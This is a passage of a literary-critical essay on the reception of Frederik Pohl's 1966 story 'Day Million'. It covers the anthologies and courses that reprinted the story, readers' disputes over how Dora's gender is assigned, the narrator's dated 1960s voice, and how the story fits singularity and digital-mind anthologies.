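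Lester del Rey said in 1974, only eight years after publication, that he found nothing old in the story. He had also written a novel with Pohl and was introducing a book of his stories, so he was hardly a neutral judge. Robert Silverberg had less reason to be kind, and he put the story in at least three of his anthologies. In one of them, *Worlds of Wonder* (1987), he wrote that every sentence showed a lifetime spent "attaining the broadest and deepest possible understanding of the universe". This is too generous to a story that misjudges its own date by more than two centuries. It would be easier to defend the smaller claim that Pohl fits chromosomes, radiation, Arcturus, an Assyrian king and the power consumption of Portugal into five pages and hardly stops to explain any of them. According to a blogger writing in 2024, Silverberg praised the style and suggested almost immediately that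 nobody should do it again.

### What they took it to be about

Editors have included "Day Million" in anthologies on several different themes. Pamela Sargent used it in *Bio-Futures* (1976), a collection about altered bodies, and it appeared the same year in a textbook, *Marriage and the Family Through Science Fiction*. Richard Glyn Jones, whom Locus lists as the editor, put it in *Cybersex* (1996), and Gardner Dozois chose it for *The Furthest Horizon* (2000), which is about the far future. These themes are only rough evidence of how the editors read the story, because a good five-page story by a famous author is easy to fit into almost any anthology. Still, the titles match different parts of it. Sargent's suits Dora's gills, and the textbook's suits the wedding. "Cybersex" fits less well than it first appears, since the word usually means two people using computers to reach each other,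 and Don and Dora use theirs separately.

*The Ascent of Wonder* (1994) is the most surprising of these books, because David Hartwell and Kathryn Cramer devoted it to hard science fiction, the branch of the genre that is most careful about its science. Pohl's narrator takes little such care, and won't even explain what Don does at work. The 2024 blogger objects that a centrifuge would make a terrible heart, because it would separate the blood, which needs to stay mixed. Pohl may have been thinking of a centrifugal pump, which drives liquid along with spinning blades, and which surgeons now implant in patients with failing hearts. But the story's best claim to be hard science fiction is that Pohl takes a single proposition about the nervous system, that experience happens in the brain, and follows it as far as a marriage in which the couple never meet.

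Dozois's "far future" is also generous, given that Day Million is only 773 years after 1966. Some readers had good reason to think it was later. Science Fiction Ruminations quotes the opening from the 1967 anthology, which places the day "about ten thousand years from now", while the text in *The Best of Frederik Pohl* gives about a thousand. The larger number is wrong for the millionth day of the Christian era. The 2024 blogger, who had also read "ten thousand", wonders whether Pohl did the sum in his head with a hundred days to the year. On first reading, the blogger took the title to mean a day a million years away. A 2003 Italian translation is called *Fra un milione di giorni*, "A million days from now", which would put Dora about two thousand years later than Pohl did. These mistakes do the story little harm. Readers who believe in ten thousand years will probably find Dora easier to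 accept, but they miss the narrator's more startling suggestion that so much could change in a thousand.

Teachers have used the story nearly as much as anthologists have. Robin Scott Wilson reprinted it in *Those Who Can* (1973), and Author Wars' *On Velocity Exercises* records an essay that Pohl contributed to the same book. *The Wesleyan Anthology of Science Fiction* (2010) also includes the story. That anthology began as a project of the scholarly journal *Science Fiction Studies*, and the Science Fiction Awards Database ranks it as the most authoritative of a group of teaching anthologies. "Day Million" probably appeals to teachers because a class can read it in ten minutes and the narrator starts an argument that students can continue.

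### Who decides that Dora is a girl

Much of the later discussion concerns Dora's sex. In his afterword, Pohl described gender in the story as "a matter of choice", but he didn't say whose choice, and Dora didn't make it herself.

The reviewer at Science Fiction Ruminations gives the story four out of five, calls Pohl's views "remarkably progressive" and thinks it belongs in any class on gender in science fiction. The reviewer also writes that Dora decides to have a sex change, but in the story other people decide this for her while she is a ball of cells. The narrator says that people in Day Million did this "often, on purpose, because they wanted to", and a modern reader naturally assumes that the people who wanted it were the ones who changed. The reviewer also quotes the story as speaking of a child's "attitudes", which would be the child's own, where the text in *The Best of Frederik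 Pohl* has "aptitudes".

The same reviewer believes Pohl is arguing that gender is fluid and socially constructed, but the story suggests nearly the opposite. Pohl separates being a woman from having two X chromosomes, which was bold in a men's magazine in 1966. However, he replaces the chromosomes with an inborn talent that experts can detect before birth. Once they have found it, Dora's gender is fixed, and society only acts on their finding.

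The 2024 blogger noticed this and disliked it. The blogger argues that the people of Day Million have repeated the problem they meant to solve, because outsiders still tell a person what her gender is before she could agree. What looks like freeing gender might be "a shackling of gender". The blogger also doubts the science, arguing that nobody could read a person's future wishes from an embryo because both genes and upbringing shape people.

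The complaint about consent needs some care, since nobody consents to being born a boy or a girl in 1966 either. The difference is that in Dora's case somebody is responsible for the outcome and could get it wrong. The narrator's comparison with the Juilliard School obscures this, because a musical child can turn down the scholarship, or take it and give up the violin at twenty. Pohl never says whether Dora could change her mind. Given what Don has had done to himself, she very likely could, and a sentence saying so would have answered most of the objection.

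It would also have made her more like the people in histories of transgender science fiction, which tend to leave her out. Morgan's *Changing Images of Trans People in Science Fiction and Fantasy Literature* covers novels from Heinlein onwards and doesn't mention "Day Million". Morgan describes most transsexual people as certain that their real gender is not the one they were assigned at birth, but Dora was a girl when she was born and has apparently never wished to be anything else. She is closer to people with androgen insensitivity syndrome, which Morgan explains in a note. They have one X and one Y chromosome but develop bodies that look female, and doctors generally pronounce them girls. Some find out only when they fail a sex test at a sporting event. Pohl's narrator presumably means these women when he tells the reader that he may already have admired one in the street.

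SF Encyclopedia's *Transgender SF* omits the story too, but it describes two others that are useful for comparison. In Theodore Sturgeon's *Venus Plus X* (1960), surgeons make everyone a hermaphrodite shortly after birth, and the result may be a utopia. In Joanna Russ's *The Female Man* (1975), a society of men puts boys through tests of masculinity, forces those who fail badly to become women, and uses them as wives or sex slaves. Russ's men and Dora's embryologists follow the same steps. They assess a child, conclude that it would make a better woman, and alter it. Russ considers who gives the test and what they want from it, whereas Pohl assumes that the examiners are kind and gives Dora a job making audiences pant.

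Teachers have still assigned the story in courses on gender. Ursula K. Le Guin and Brian Attebery included it in *The Norton Book of Science Fiction* (1993), and it was on the syllabus of a Women's Studies course called "Gender & Science Fiction" in spring 2011. The course's teacher, writing in Mumpsimus' *Teaching with The Wesleyan Anthology of Science Fiction* (2011), found "rich resonances" between Pohl's story and four others on the syllabus. One was Samuel R. Delany's "Aye, and Gomorrah", about astronauts made sexless by surgery and the people who desire them. A 2017 course at New York City College of Technology paired "Day Million" with Russ's "The Second Inquisition". The questions in City Tech OpenLab's *Course Questions* (2017) include whether the word "man" refers to a person's gender or sexuality, and what Don did in the spaceship.

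### A voice from 1966

Later readers have found parts of the story dated, contrary to del Rey's "nothing old". In 2011 Pohl recorded a reading of about nineteen minutes for a podcast, which Willis, in *AboutSF AUDIO*, introduced as both "incredibly old and stunningly fresh". Willis attributes its age to the narrator's audience, heterosexual men who read men's magazines, drove red sports cars and didn't care much for "queers". Willis thinks readers have mostly come to share Pohl's liberal views, but that the story is probably harder to enjoy now because so much of it is addressed to people who didn't share them. A Goodreads reader who skimmed it again in early 2024 saw "60s sleaze".

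The narrator's argument is a problem as well as the vocabulary. When he rebukes the reader for his slur, his only defence is that Dora's body is a woman's, and a desirable one. He never says that a love story about two men would have been fine. He accepts the bigot's premise and disputes only the facts, which was probably the quickest way to win the argument in *Rogue*. This does nothing for gay readers, and it gives women no role except to be looked at. The 2024 blogger points out that Frank M. Robinson, the *Rogue* editor credited with publishing the story, was himself gay.

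Asked to name the most disappointing of the most praised stories, the blogger chose "Day Million", mainly because it hardly ever lets the reader sink into what the novelist John Gardner called the "fictive dream", the vivid and continuous illusion that a story is happening. The blogger says readers never fall in love with the two characters who are supposed to be falling in love. The blogger also can't see why the narrator expects such outrage, since few science fiction readers would feel any, and concludes that the story is best read as a speculative essay.

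That description is fair, but a fuller portrait of Don and Dora would have led readers to ask what the analogues feel, and Pohl had reasons not to draw attention to that question. The imagined reader has also aged better than the blogger allows. He was an insult to whoever held the magazine in 1966, but to a student in a Women's Studies class forty-five years later he is a character with a steak and a stale drink, and she overhears the narrator shouting at him. His habits may seem nearly as strange to her as Dora's, so she can see the point of the closing question, about how he would look to Attila, without having to imagine Attila's view.

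### Among digital minds

In 2012 James Patrick Kelly and John Kessel included the story in *Digital Rapture* (Tachyon Publications), an anthology about the singularity, the supposed point at which technical progress becomes too fast for anyone to foresee what follows. The story is third in the book, after Isaac Asimov's "The Last Question" and the physicist J. D. Bernal's chapter "The Flesh". Vernor Vinge's essay "The Coming Technological Singularity" (1993), which made the idea famous, comes soon after.

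Pohl's story fits the anthology *Digital Rapture* because it has both stored personalities and a "maybe even exponential" curve of progress. Publishers Weekly's review identifies the anthology's theme as our fascination with the beings who will replace us "just as we replaced earlier hominids". Pohl's narrator makes nearly the same comparison, using australopithecines.

But the fit is only partial. Vinge expected the break to come from machines more intelligent than people, and there are none in "Day Million", where the symbol manipulator is a household appliance. Dora's contemporaries have enormous power but still go to work, fall in love and whisper at weddings. The story also differs from the other early pieces in the book, which tend towards the merging of minds. Don and Dora have the technology for something similar but use it to live apart, whereas Asimov's story ends with human minds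 fusing with a vast computer, and Bernal imagined brains leaving their bodies and joining into compound minds.

Outside science fiction, the story has had little visible influence on thinking about digital minds. Pohl didn't mention it when he wrote about mind transplants with Moravec. Philosophers and futurists seem rarely to cite it by name. Writers on AI companions don't appear to have adopted it as a precedent either, although a lover available at the touch of a switch might look like an obvious one. Readers interested in Pohl's stored minds are more likely to start with his later Heechee novels, whose hero continues after death as a machine-stored personality. The title of *Year Million*, Damien Broderick's anthology of fourteen essays on the very distant future, may deliberately echo Pohl's, but that is weak evidence of influence.

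The clearest attempt to apply the story to real technology is still an essay in Fiction Writers Review that compares the analogues with OkCupid's matching. For the essayist, who learned of the story from a former professor, the important difference is that a dating site has only what people know and are willing to say about themselves. It can therefore only predict whether a couple will get on, while Don and Dora exchange their whole personalities. The essayist also worries about having nothing left to learn. Greg Egan's "Closer", which the 2011 class read along with "Day Million", takes this worry further. Its couple arrange for their minds to become identical for several hours, and separate soon afterwards because they know each other too well.
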